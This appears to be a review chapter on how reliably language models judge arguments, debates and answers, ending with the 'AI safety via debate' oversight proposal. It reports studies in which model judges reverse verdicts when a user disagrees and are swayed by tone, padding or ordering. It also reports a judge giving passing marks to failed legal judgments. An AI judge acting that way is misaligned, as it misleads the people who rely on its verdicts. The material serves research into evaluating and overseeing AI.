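A judge may give a fluent objection a high score because of its reasons, its fluency, or both. An experimenter can test this by changing only the presentation and asking for a new verdict. For example, the experimenter could correct the spelling in the badly spelled but potentially decisive speed-camera objection and leave the point about the 2024 installation date unchanged. If the score rises, the judge was partly scoring the spelling.

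A judge that gives every objection 0.5 would pass this test perfectly but fail the reverse test, in which the experimenter damages the reasoning and keeps the style. For example, the experimenter could change the installation date in the objection to 2022, so that the cameras were up in time. The objection would then have no force, and its score should fall sharply even though only one number has changed.

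Both tests are hard to control. A rewrite meant to change the tone can also make the reasoning harder to follow. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had people check three kinds of rewritten answer, and they found no measurable difference in quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) used only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one, to keep length from distorting its tests of other features.

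### From the first catalogues to the judges of 2026

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described how models judging chat assistants favoured answers in a particular position, longer answers and their own answers. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that invented references and rich formatting swayed both model and human judges. Also in 2024, Ye and colleagues collected twelve biases in a benchmark called CALM and found that several affected even strong models.

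*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) repeated nine of CALM's tests in October 2026. Two of the judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, came from the original experiment, and five were models from 2026. Each judge was told to ignore the order and length of two answers to a question and choose the better one. It then chose again after the experimenters changed one feature.

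Lukassen and colleagues also sent the judge each original pair twice to measure how often its verdict changed at random. They subtracted that rate from the share of verdicts that changed with the new feature. For example, if 30% of verdicts change when an answer gains a citation and 10% change when the judge sees the same pair again, the effect of the citation is 20 percentage points.

Lukassen and colleagues also corrected a weakness in CALM, which pads only the worse answer. A judge biased against padding would then look accurate, because its bias favors the right choice. They padded the better answers as well, and did the same with citations.

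The order of the answers affects the newer judges much less than the older ones. Swapping the answers changed 37% of one older judge's verdicts and 21% of the other's beyond chance, but at most 6% of any 2026 judge's. A claim that most people preferred the worse answer also hardly affected the newer judges.

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, whereas all five newer judges penalised padding and rejected some better answers because of it. Emotional wording affected the newer judges as much as the older ones. The table shows how often judges chose the better answer before and after the experimenters padded one of the answers or rewrote it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

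| Judge | Original answers | After padding or a change of tone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 84% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 81% |

Some of these changed verdicts may have been reasonable. Both answers in each pair reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. In one angry version, the writer asks whether they really have to spell out the price of two cars, then adds it up correctly. A judge asked which answer is better overall could fairly prefer a calmer one. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests that some altered more than the tone.

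This defence doesn't work for a judge of argument strength, because under LMCA's rubric, padding shouldn't lower an objection's strength score. But these judges were comparing answers to questions, so the results could be different for padded or angry objections.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges but were more easily swayed. The order of the answers affected the judgments of all eight. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

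Presentation mainly affects verdicts that a model is unsure of. In most of the tests, models changed 30% of the verdicts to which they had assigned a probability below 60%, compared with 3% of those above 90%. The exceptions were an emotional tone and a citation on the better answer, which also overturned confident verdicts.

### Bad evidence in a good style

CALM includes a version of the reverse test, in which GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the better answer with broken reasoning but the same final result. The decision models typically lowered their probability for that answer by 83 percentage points. But the rewrites were absurd. One calculates the price of a pen using unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. The rewrites changed the style as much as the logic, so the models may have been responding to the strange text rather than the broken reasoning.

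Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested much subtler flaws. They showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest. In some versions it described a sensible method with valid statistics, and in others the same method with impossible ones.

For example, the source might report that 75% of 2,400 customers stayed, with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. A sample of that size gives an interval about 3.5 points wide, so the reported one is nearly 60 times too narrow.

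Pradhan and Goley measured how far the model moved from the other sources' average toward the dissenting figure:

influence = (model's estimate − others' average) / (dissenting figure − others' average)

An influence score of 0 means the model ignored the dissenter, and 1 means it adopted the dissenter's figure. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average score of 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. GPT-5.4's scores were 0.58 and 0.48. Across all the models, adding impossible statistics to the description of the method had about 74% of the effect of adding valid ones.

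Lack of knowledge explains only some of this. When the models reviewed the claim about the confidence interval by itself, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. But for an impossible result from a marketing experiment, no model found the flaw in more than 23% of reviews.

Jargon gave the dissenter almost no influence over the models when it came from the wrong field. The models' judgments seem to have depended on whether the method suited the question, but not on whether the numbers were possible.

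Telling the models to verify the statistics helped some of them. Pradhan and Goley conclude that these instructions made models more sceptical of valid and impossible statistics alike. That seems to understate the benefit for Opus 4.5, whose influence score fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and only 0.05 for valid ones. The same instruction reduced the influence of both on Claude Sonnet 4.5 about equally.

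Hwang and colleagues found in 2025 that persuasive wording can raise a model judge's score for a wrong mathematical solution. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), models judged answers to questions about images. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted their verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did, even though the image, question and answer stayed the same.

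### Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

Sonnet 4.5 sometimes questioned the impossible interval but still relied on the source. In one case, the other sources put customer retention at about 82% and the dissenter put it at 49%. Sonnet wrote that the interval looked suspicious, then estimated 52% to 55%, which is an influence of 0.82 to 0.91. Among the models whose reasoning Pradhan and Goley could read, those that questioned the interval still endorsed the source roughly half to three-quarters of the time. So even when a judge's explanation includes a correct criticism, that criticism may not have affected the verdict.

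In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied the opposite problem, in which something irrelevant affects the verdict and the judge then gives a plausible-sounding reason for it. They had a language model write pairs of summaries with the same content in different words. They then padded one summary or made it sound more certain, and asked five small open-weight models which was better and why.

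| Method of judging | More verdicts for the padded summary | More verdicts for the confident summary |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a brief explanation | 4 to 11 points | 4 to 11 points |
| Verdict guided by criteria such as accuracy and fluency | 9 to 14 points | 8 to 14 points |
| Notes with quotations first, then scores based only on the notes | 0 to 2 points | 0 to 2 points |

A list of criteria made the judges easier to sway. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency give a judge more opportunities to reward an assertive tone.

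The explanations also changed with the wording. When judges briefly explained their verdicts, 30% to 55% of the explanations echoed the padding, for instance by treating it as detail, and 48% to 67% echoed the confident tone.

These echoes don't show that the judges invented their reasons after reaching a verdict. A judge might mistake repetition for detail and prefer the longer summary because of that mistake. "It is more detailed" would then correctly explain the verdict, even though the summary isn't more detailed. Or the judge might simply favor long texts and cite detail because it sounds like a better reason. An experimenter would have to change the judge's stated reasons and see whether the verdict changes too to distinguish these explanations.

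The method with notes comes closest to this, because the judge must commit to its evidence before scoring. Its verdicts barely changed, but it also declared 82% to 94% of the equal pairs tied, while judges that gave an immediate verdict almost never declared ties. A tie is the right answer for two summaries with the same content, so this is a real improvement, but these ties are weaker evidence of how well the method works when one text is better.

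In another test, the judges saw false labels attributing each summary to either a person's program or a language model, and then saw the true labels. Those that had given an immediate verdict changed it 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for those that had made notes. But false labels alone had hardly changed the immediate verdicts, so the judges may have been reacting more to the correction than to the labels' content. All five judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models could behave quite differently. The paper also gives no margins of error.

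### When a change of verdict is reasonable

One could object that confidence and cited sources are sometimes real evidence. If an objector writes "certainly" in 60% of their correct objections and 20% of their wrong ones, the word triples the odds that an objection is correct. A judge that disregarded it would be ignoring useful evidence.

In an experiment, the experimenter adds a confident word without regard to who is right, so the word carries no information, but the judge can't know this. A judge that trusts confident writers might be following a policy that usually works but is useless in the experiment.

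How much this excuses the judge depends on whether it can check the reasons itself. If it can't follow a technical argument, the author's confidence may be among the best evidence it has. But the speed-camera objection states its reason, and anyone can check the date against the council's records, so adding "certainly" should make almost no difference. If objectors learn that the judge rewards confidence, they will all sound confident, and the word will lose whatever value it had as evidence.

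The reverse policy, marking down anyone who admits uncertainty, would also do harm by discouraging honest writers from saying how sure they are. Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that model judges, unlike people, penalised expressions of uncertainty.

The case for using a source's track record is stronger. Suppose one witness has been right 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, and they disagree about which of two things happened. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the better witness's version are (0.9 × 0.4) to (0.1 × 0.6), or 6 to 1. If the witnesses swapped records, the odds in favour of that same version would fall to 1 to 6, so a judge that ignored the swap would be making a serious mistake.

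In 2024, Wan and colleagues asked what kinds of evidence convince language models. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) studied a similar question in *What Counts as Evidence?* by giving 13 models conflicting reports from two sources. They swapped the sources' track records, kept everything else the same, and measured how far the models' choices moved toward the newly reliable source. They also asked each model separately which source had the better record.

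| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Shift in choices after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99% or more | 0 points |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but they differed greatly in how much they used that information. GPT-5.4 relied mostly on other evidence. Its choices moved by 70 points depending on whether the reports rested on independent observations. Independence is also a good reason to believe a report. Qwen3.5-27B's choices moved by 44 points when the reports appeared in a different order, although order is not a good reason to believe a report.

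A test of claimed authority therefore has to specify whether the authority is genuine. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiment, adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised a typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, and adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. The citations made the models less likely to choose the answers that contained them. Some of the citations warranted distrust, such as one that credited Nelson Mandela with a remark about a young bird leaving its nest. Only an experiment with real citations could show whether reliable sources have the same effect.

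A speaker's title doesn't automatically raise models' ratings either. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) repeated, with language models, a study in which people from 24 countries rated mystical-sounding statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual leader. People found the scientist more credible, but the models rated the spiritual leader higher. When the leader's statements used the language of physics instead, the models rated the leader much lower than before. Their ratings seem to have depended on whether the speaker suited the subject, though the study used only two statements of each kind.

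### Models as judges of hard legal cases

In court, a judge that never responds to argument is as bad as one that always agrees with the better speaker. Suttle and Lillis (2026) propose in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a good judge should be persuadable, but not unduly so. They tested 20 model-judge set-ups on 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case, so competent lawyers could reasonably take either side.

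Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. In each trial, the judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, written by different advocates. The advocates' sides were chosen at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if the arguments made no difference.

Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability for two advocates as:

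persuadability = |wins for one − wins for the other| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, this measure is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25, the amount by which its win rate exceeds 50%. All the judges were persuadable to some extent. Depending on the judge, the more successful advocate in each pair won 58% to 70% of the time, averaged over all pairs.

The table shows six of the judges. The first column of figures uses the pair of advocates with the largest gap. For the last column, Suttle and Lillis first asked the judge to decide without arguments, then gave it a single argument for the other side.

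| Judge | Stronger advocate won | Verdict changed when the parties' order was reversed | Verdict changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano | 63% | 58% | 82% |

(Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro for the last two columns. GPT-5 nano used minimal reasoning, and the other models that allow a choice used their higher setting.)

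GPT-5 nano changed most of its verdicts when the parties appeared in a different order and usually gave in when it was given only one side, although it looks like the most independent judge from the first column alone. It apparently resisted the stronger advocate because it couldn't distinguish the stronger argument from the weaker one, whereas Gemini seems to have resisted because it had assessed the case itself.

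Some of the changes after reordering were random. Without any arguments, Gemini gave its more common answer 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree by chance in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of cases. Its 11% rate of change after reordering is therefore no evidence that order mattered. Sonnet gave its more common answer 97% of the time, so chance could explain changes in at most 6% of cases. Its 18% rate of change probably does reflect the order, unless the arguments made its decisions less stable.

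Suttle and Lillis gave each judge the same one-sided argument in a conversation that included its own earlier decision. The facts and the argument were the same, but the argument now came from a user who disagreed with the model. Sonnet changed its verdict 55% of the time instead of 11%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning did so 88% of the time instead of 29%. GPT-5.1 moved slightly the other way, from 17% to 11%.

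The main experiment can't separate content from style as neatly, because a better advocate may find better arguments or express the same ones more convincingly. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate them by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. When two copies of the same advocate competed, the one with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, winning between 51% and 68% of the time. This suggests that content mattered at least a little. The eight results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the judges were choosing between arguments from the same small collection.

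Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it the worst. The model judges may have been responding to features that the graduates considered unimportant, or the graduates may have been unreliable, since they agreed with each other on only 100 of the pairs (kappa = 0.12).

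Suttle and Lillis don't say how much persuadability is too much, which they regard as a political question. It isn't obviously excessive for a stronger advocate to win 67% of the time before Gemini in cases that divided real appeal judges, especially if that advocate found better arguments. A 90% win rate is harder to accept, because the outcome would then depend mostly on which advocate a party had. Changing a verdict because the parties appear in a different order is a mistake even in a hard case.

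### High marks for failed judgments

A Polish examination provides a natural example of well-written answers with poor legal reasoning. Candidates for the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, must write a judgment in an invented case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 2025 examination, and the official examination committee marked their work. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments using the same criteria, with a correct legal analysis for comparison.

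| Author of the judgment | Substance: committee | Substance: GPT-4o | Language: committee | Language: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30/90 | 80/90 | 7/10 | 8/10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23/90 | 82/90 | 7/10 | 8/10 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 5/90 | 77/90 | 3/10 | 8/10 |

The pass mark was 50 out of 100. The committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o scored them between 85 and 90. They disagreed most about the use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave every judgment 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each one 28. The models had cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions, or repeated those already in the question without interpreting them.

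Karp and colleagues think that GPT-4o concentrated on surface features. Fluency might explain its mark for GPT-4.1's judgment, which the committee found deceptively professional at first sight. But fluency can't explain why GPT-4o gave Bielik's judgment 85 out of 100, only 3 points less, when the committee found it badly structured and barely intelligible. A general tendency to avoid low marks explains this better than a preference for good writing, though three judgments and one grader from 2024 are too few to settle the matter.

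## Judging whole debates: speeches and networks of replies

Judging a debate takes more than assessing each argument well, because the judge has to combine many arguments into one verdict. An objection that seemed decisive can lose its force when somebody answers it, and an excellent reply matters little if nobody relied on the point it refutes. An opening speech also contains several arguments, but it is simpler to judge because nobody has replied to them yet.

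### Rating opening speeches

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) compared 23 models' ratings of 631 opening speeches with people's ratings. The speeches averaged 614 words and covered 76 topics. Slonim and colleagues had collected the speeches and human ratings for a 2021 paper on Project Debater, an IBM system that debated people. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches. Programs produced the other 479, some by generating text and others by stringing together arguments that people had written.

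For each speech, fifteen experienced raters rated their agreement with the statement "This speech is a good opening speech for supporting the topic" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The models received much the same instructions. A single score therefore covers the speech's reasons, organisation and style.

Sternlicht and colleagues measured agreement by calculating kappa for pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, then recalculating it with a model in place of one person. Some models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, and Alibaba's Qwen-72B agreed with people even more closely.

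They also compared each model's ranking of the speeches with the ranking from the average human scores, using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and a tau of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on 75% of pairs. (Sternlicht and colleagues used a version that allows for ties.)

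Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly on both measures, and agreement jumped at about that size. Among larger models, size and general ability predicted performance less reliably. The 7-billion and 14-billion versions of Qwen had higher kappas than GPT-4o, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 ranked the speeches worse than its general ability would suggest. Asking for a sentence or two of justification before the score slightly helped most of the larger models.

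The two measures sometimes ranked models differently. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the 70-billion-parameter version but a lower tau, probably because it used the 1-to-5 scale more as people do and was worse at ordering the speeches.

The stronger models generally gave lower scores than people did, mostly to speeches written by programs. Qwen-72B gave the expert debaters' speeches an average of about 4, as people did. But it gave speeches from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human average.

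Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong judges may be more decisive, and that averaging 15 people's scores smooths out the extremes. Averaging narrows the range of scores for individual speeches but doesn't change the average for a whole group of speeches, so it can't explain a gap of almost two points.

The low scores the models gave may have been correct. One GPT-2 speech in favour of raising fuel tax argues that the tax will "reduce the cost of fuel". It also contradicts itself by saying that the people in power right now are very different from the people in power right now. If this speech is typical, the models probably judged argument strength better than the human raters did, and scored worse on the benchmark because of it.

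A focus on coherence could explain both this harshness and the high marks that another Qwen model gave to weak objections in LMCA, though the two seem to conflict. A judge that relied heavily on coherence would rightly be severe on the GPT-2 speech, which is visibly incoherent, but too generous to the objections, which often read well.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches and gave them to the best judge from each of five model families. All five judges, including those from Anthropic and Meta, which had no obvious reason to favour an OpenAI model, rated these speeches above the expert debaters'. No people rated the new speeches. The judges may have preferred GPT-4.1's arguments or only its presentation, because the experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings, with repeated words and asides such as "I don't know", while GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with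 an introduction and a summary.

Combining the scores of several strong judges didn't improve agreement with people, perhaps because the judges mostly differed from people in the same ways.

### A rule for combining attacks and supports

When people in a debate reply to each other, the judge has to track which arguments have survived the replies. Researchers in formal argumentation draw the debate as a graph, with arguments as points and arrows showing which arguments attack or support others. Pollock's rule labels each argument as defeated or undefeated. Other rules give each argument a score between 0 and 1, which suits debates where most attacks only partly succeed.

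One of these rules is DF-QuAD, short for Discontinuity-Free Quantitative Argumentation Debate. Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, introduced it for decisions such as choosing between engineering designs. Each argument starts with a base score, its strength before anyone has responded. The rule then combines the scores of all its attackers into a total attack A:

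A = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

Two attackers at 0.5 give a total of 0.75, and no number of attackers can take it above 1. The same formula combines the supporters into a total support S. With no attackers A is 0, and with no supporters S is 0. The final score, in the version that Rago, Čyras and Toni set out in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, is:

- base − base × (A − S), if the attack is at least as strong as the support
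- base + (1 − base) × (S − A), if the support is stronger

Suppose the claim that speed cameras made a town's roads safer starts at 0.5. An objector points out that crashes fell just as steeply in the next town, which has no cameras, and this attack has a score of 0.8. A supporter reports that drivers slow down near the cameras, with a score of 0.4. The claim's final score is:

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.30

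Someone then replies that the next town had rebuilt its most dangerous junction that year. If this reply has a strength of 0.5, it cuts the objection to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Attack and support are now equal, so the claim returns to 0.5. The reply doesn't address whether speed cameras work, but it restores the claim by weakening the objection.

The older QuAD rule calculates one score from the attackers alone and another from the supporters alone, then averages them if the argument has both. In the speed-camera example, these scores are 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 and 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7, so the claim scores 0.40 instead of 0.30. After the reply, the claim's score returns to 0.5 under either rule.

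QuAD can make an argument's score jump suddenly. An argument that starts at 0.5 and has one attacker with a score of 1 falls to 0. Adding a supporter with a score of only 0.01 raises it to about 0.25, because QuAD then averages the score based on attackers alone with the score based on supporters alone. Under DF-QuAD, the same supporter raises it only to 0.005. Even so, Rago and colleagues found that either rule could be useful, depending on the application.

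### Ranking arguments without the graph

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models' rankings of the arguments in a debate match those of the older QuAD rule. It uses the three acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men* and 19 short debates from DebatePedia, a collection of arguments for and against various policies. People had already marked which arguments attacked or supported which others.

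QuAD had this graph, but the models received only a numbered list of the arguments in their original order. They had to work out the connections and rank the arguments from strongest to weakest. The table shows the average correlation between QuAD's rankings and those of four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B).

| Instructions | DebatePedia (about 13 arguments each) | Act 3 (11 arguments) | Act 2 (33) | Act 1 (39) |
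|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Three solved examples | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reasoning and three solved examples | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

When the models were given only the question, their rankings agreed little with QuAD's. Reasoning and examples brought them much closer, but the highest scores were still only 0.54 on DebatePedia (GPT-4o) and 0.61 on the play (Llama 3 on the short Act 3).

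The models did worse on the two long acts than on the short one. Three acts are too few to show that length was the cause, since the acts also differ in content. But the DebatePedia results also suggest that length matters, because those debates are short and the models did relatively well on them.

To test the effect of order, Sanayei and colleagues shuffled each debate in five ways without changing which argument responded to which, and retested Llama 3. With reasoning and three examples, its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. In a few other set-ups it hardly changed.

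Some of this drop is excusable. People usually reply soon after the argument they are answering, so shuffling removes real evidence about who is answering whom. A human reader would probably struggle with the shuffled versions too.

Sanayei and colleagues also asked the models to write out the graph. With three solved examples, the models did this fairly well on DebatePedia, with an F1 score of 0.71, counting a connection as correct only if both arguments and the type of connection were right. But with the same set-up, the models' rankings had a correlation of only 0.46 with QuAD's. The models seem to have lost a good deal of accuracy when they combined the connections into a ranking, a step that an ordinary program could have done without error.

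Ties may also have lowered the correlations. Every argument started with a score of 0.5, and any argument that nobody attacked or supported kept that score, but the models had to put all the arguments in a strict order. If 10 of 13 arguments are tied and share an average rank, a strict order can reach a correlation of at most about 0.74.

A larger problem is that QuAD's ranking is a poor guide to argument strength when all the arguments start with the same score. In a DebatePedia debate about random breath tests for drivers, one argument in favour cites a review that found about 20% fewer alcohol-related crashes in American states with sobriety checkpoints. Someone objects that heavy repeat drinkers are unlikely to be deterred. This may limit how much the tests can achieve, but it doesn't contradict the review's finding.

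QuAD gives the objection 0.5 because nobody answers it, and halves the review's score to 0.25, which ties the review for last among the eight arguments. A judge that recognised the review as some of the best evidence in the debate would therefore score worse for doing so. If the review had started at 0.8 and the objection at 0.1, QuAD would have given the review a final score of 0.72.

So the experiment tests whether models can follow the structure of a debate, and the 2024 models did this only moderately well. Sanayei and colleagues also tried DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, which matched the best of the four on the play but did worse than all of them on DebatePedia. Current models may do much better.

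### Six judges ranking the same debate

People who ask a model to judge a debate usually give it the whole text and ask for one verdict. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models agree on such verdicts. They had models write 7,000 arguments for 300 debates on 50 motions. Fifty of the debates had 40 arguments each, written independently of each other, and the other 250 had 20 each, written in turn. Six judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, then ranked the arguments in each debate.

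The judges disagreed a lot. In a debate about requiring police to get a warrant before searching people, an argument that warrants put searches under independent oversight came 5th of 20 in one judge's ranking and 20th in another's.

Misra and colleagues' alternative, GRASP, never asks for an overall ranking. Each judge scores how strongly one argument attacks another, from 0 to 1, for every pair in both directions. A fixed formula then combines the scores:

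score = (1 + 0.6 × defence) / (1 + attack)

Attack is the sum of the attacks on the argument, each multiplied by the attacker's own score. Defence is a similar sum over the arguments that attack those attackers. Every argument starts with a score of 1, and a computer reapplies the formula until the scores stop changing.

Suppose somebody objects to the speed-camera argument by saying that the council installed the cameras only in 2024. With an attack strength of 1, this objection reduces the argument's score to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Somebody else then shows, also with a strength of 1, that the date is a clerical error. The objection's strength falls to 0.5, and the argument's score becomes (1 + 0.6) / (1 + 0.5), or about 1.07, which is, oddly, slightly higher than if nobody had objected.

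The table shows how closely pairs of judges agreed on their rankings, averaged over all pairs.

| Method | 40 independent arguments | 20 arguments in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the whole debate | tau 0.34 (67% of pairs in the same order) | tau 0.31 (65%) |
| The same, with a definition of a well-defended argument | tau 0.39 (70%) | tau 0.06 (53%) |
| GRASP | tau 0.62 (81%) | tau 0.63 (81%) |

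With GRASP, five of the six judges ranked the warrant argument first and the sixth ranked it second. The gain was smaller at the top of the rankings, which is often the part users care about. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between two judges' top three arguments rose from 0.39 to 0.51 in the larger debates and from 0.41 to 0.49 in the smaller ones.

Just telling the judges what to look for didn't work. With the definition in the second row, they were told to favour arguments whose attackers had been answered, but in the smaller debates their rankings were almost unrelated.

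Some of GRASP's advantage probably comes from using many more judgments. A debate with 40 arguments requires 1,560 attack scores from each judge, and random errors in them largely cancel out. Misra and colleagues don't compare GRASP with the average of many overall rankings from each judge, a comparison that would show how much the formula itself contributes.

GRASP's formula may contribute little. Its rankings correlated at about −0.96 with the total attack on each argument, so adding up the attacks and ignoring the defences could give nearly the same result.

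### Agreement on a weak argument

A method that ranks arguments by how little others attack them can place irrelevant arguments near the top. In a debate about giving young people's votes more weight, one argument was that blockchain-based voting platforms could make such a system secure and transparent. That is a reason to think the plan is workable but hardly a reason to adopt it. Few of the other arguments counted much against it, and GRASP ranked it between first and third of 40 for all six judges. In their own overall rankings, the judges had placed it between 17th and 39th.

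The judges disagreed about exactly where the argument ranked overall, but none of them thought it was one of the best. GRASP made their verdicts more consistent, but it also made them worse, at least in this case.

Misra and colleagues partly accept this criticism. They say that GRASP measures only how well an argument withstands the attacks made in the debate, not whether it is true or persuasive, and that any errors in the attack scores carry over into its results. They also tested the attack scores on 12 pages from a website where people write points and a counterpoint to each. The models gave the counterpoints an average attack score of 0.76 against the points they answered, compared with 0.38 for the other arguments on the page. This shows that models can usually tell which argument answers which, but not that they can tell a good answer from a bad one.

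Another test compared GRASP with human votes on 5,717 online debates. GRASP picked the side that voters found more convincing in 49% of them, while always picking the side against the motion would have been right in about 59%. Misra and colleagues take this as evidence that withstanding attack is different from persuading people. That may be true, but random picks would give about the same result. They also used an older and much smaller language model to score the attacks in this test, and it may have scored them badly.

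### What a fixed rule leaves to the judge

A formal rule always gives the same result for the same inputs, but somebody still has to judge how strong each argument is. The untrained Qwen model gave weak model-written objections in LMCA an average of 0.72, when the expert had given them all 0.1 or less. Suppose three such objections attack a position that starts at 0.5. DF-QuAD reduces the position to 0.36 if each objection is rated 0.1, but to 0.01 if each is rated 0.72, so overrating three weak objections results in an almost total refutation.

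Repeating an objection has a similar effect. DF-QuAD treats each attacker as a separate reason, so one objection with a strength of 0.5 reduces a position's strength from 0.5 to 0.25, but three paraphrases of that objection reduce it to 0.06. On the Bayesian account, repeating an objection should change nothing. Somebody therefore has to recognize the paraphrases as one objection before applying DF-QuAD.

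The choice of rule also affects a claim's final score. In *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim about AI and jobs that starts at 0.5 and has one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.19, while two other established rules give it 0.37 and 0.41. DF-QuAD also leaves a claim's score unchanged if the claim has two attackers and one supporter, all scored 1, which seems wrong. Alfano and colleagues propose new rules that avoid such results, but they too choose between rules by which results seem reasonable.

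The best argument for using a rule anyway is that it shows where a verdict came from. Someone who thinks the breath-test review deserved better than 0.25 can dispute the 0.5 that QuAD assigned to the objection, while an overall ranking gives them nothing that specific to dispute.

One can also vary the numbers to see whether the result holds, as Hahn and Oaksford recommend for Bayesian estimates. In the speed-camera example, before anyone replies about the junction, the objection about the next town lowers the claim to 0.4 if the objection is worth 0.6, and to 0.2 if it is worth 1. But if the objection were really worth only 0.1, the claim should rise to 0.65, and a judge that gave the objection 0.8 would instead lower the claim to 0.30.

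## Does hearing a critic help a weaker judge?

A judge that overrates a single objection can get a debate wrong. That matters most when people rely on the verdict because they can't check the answer themselves, as may happen with very capable AI systems. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training such systems by having two copies argue before a human judge and rewarding the copy that wins.

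### Refuting a lie

In one of their examples, a traveller asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge only has to assess the point that Alice and Bob end up disputing, rather than compare every advantage of every destination.

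The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater's best strategy is to be honest, because the opponent will expose any falsehood.

Debate can also save the judge a lot of work. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect debaters, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

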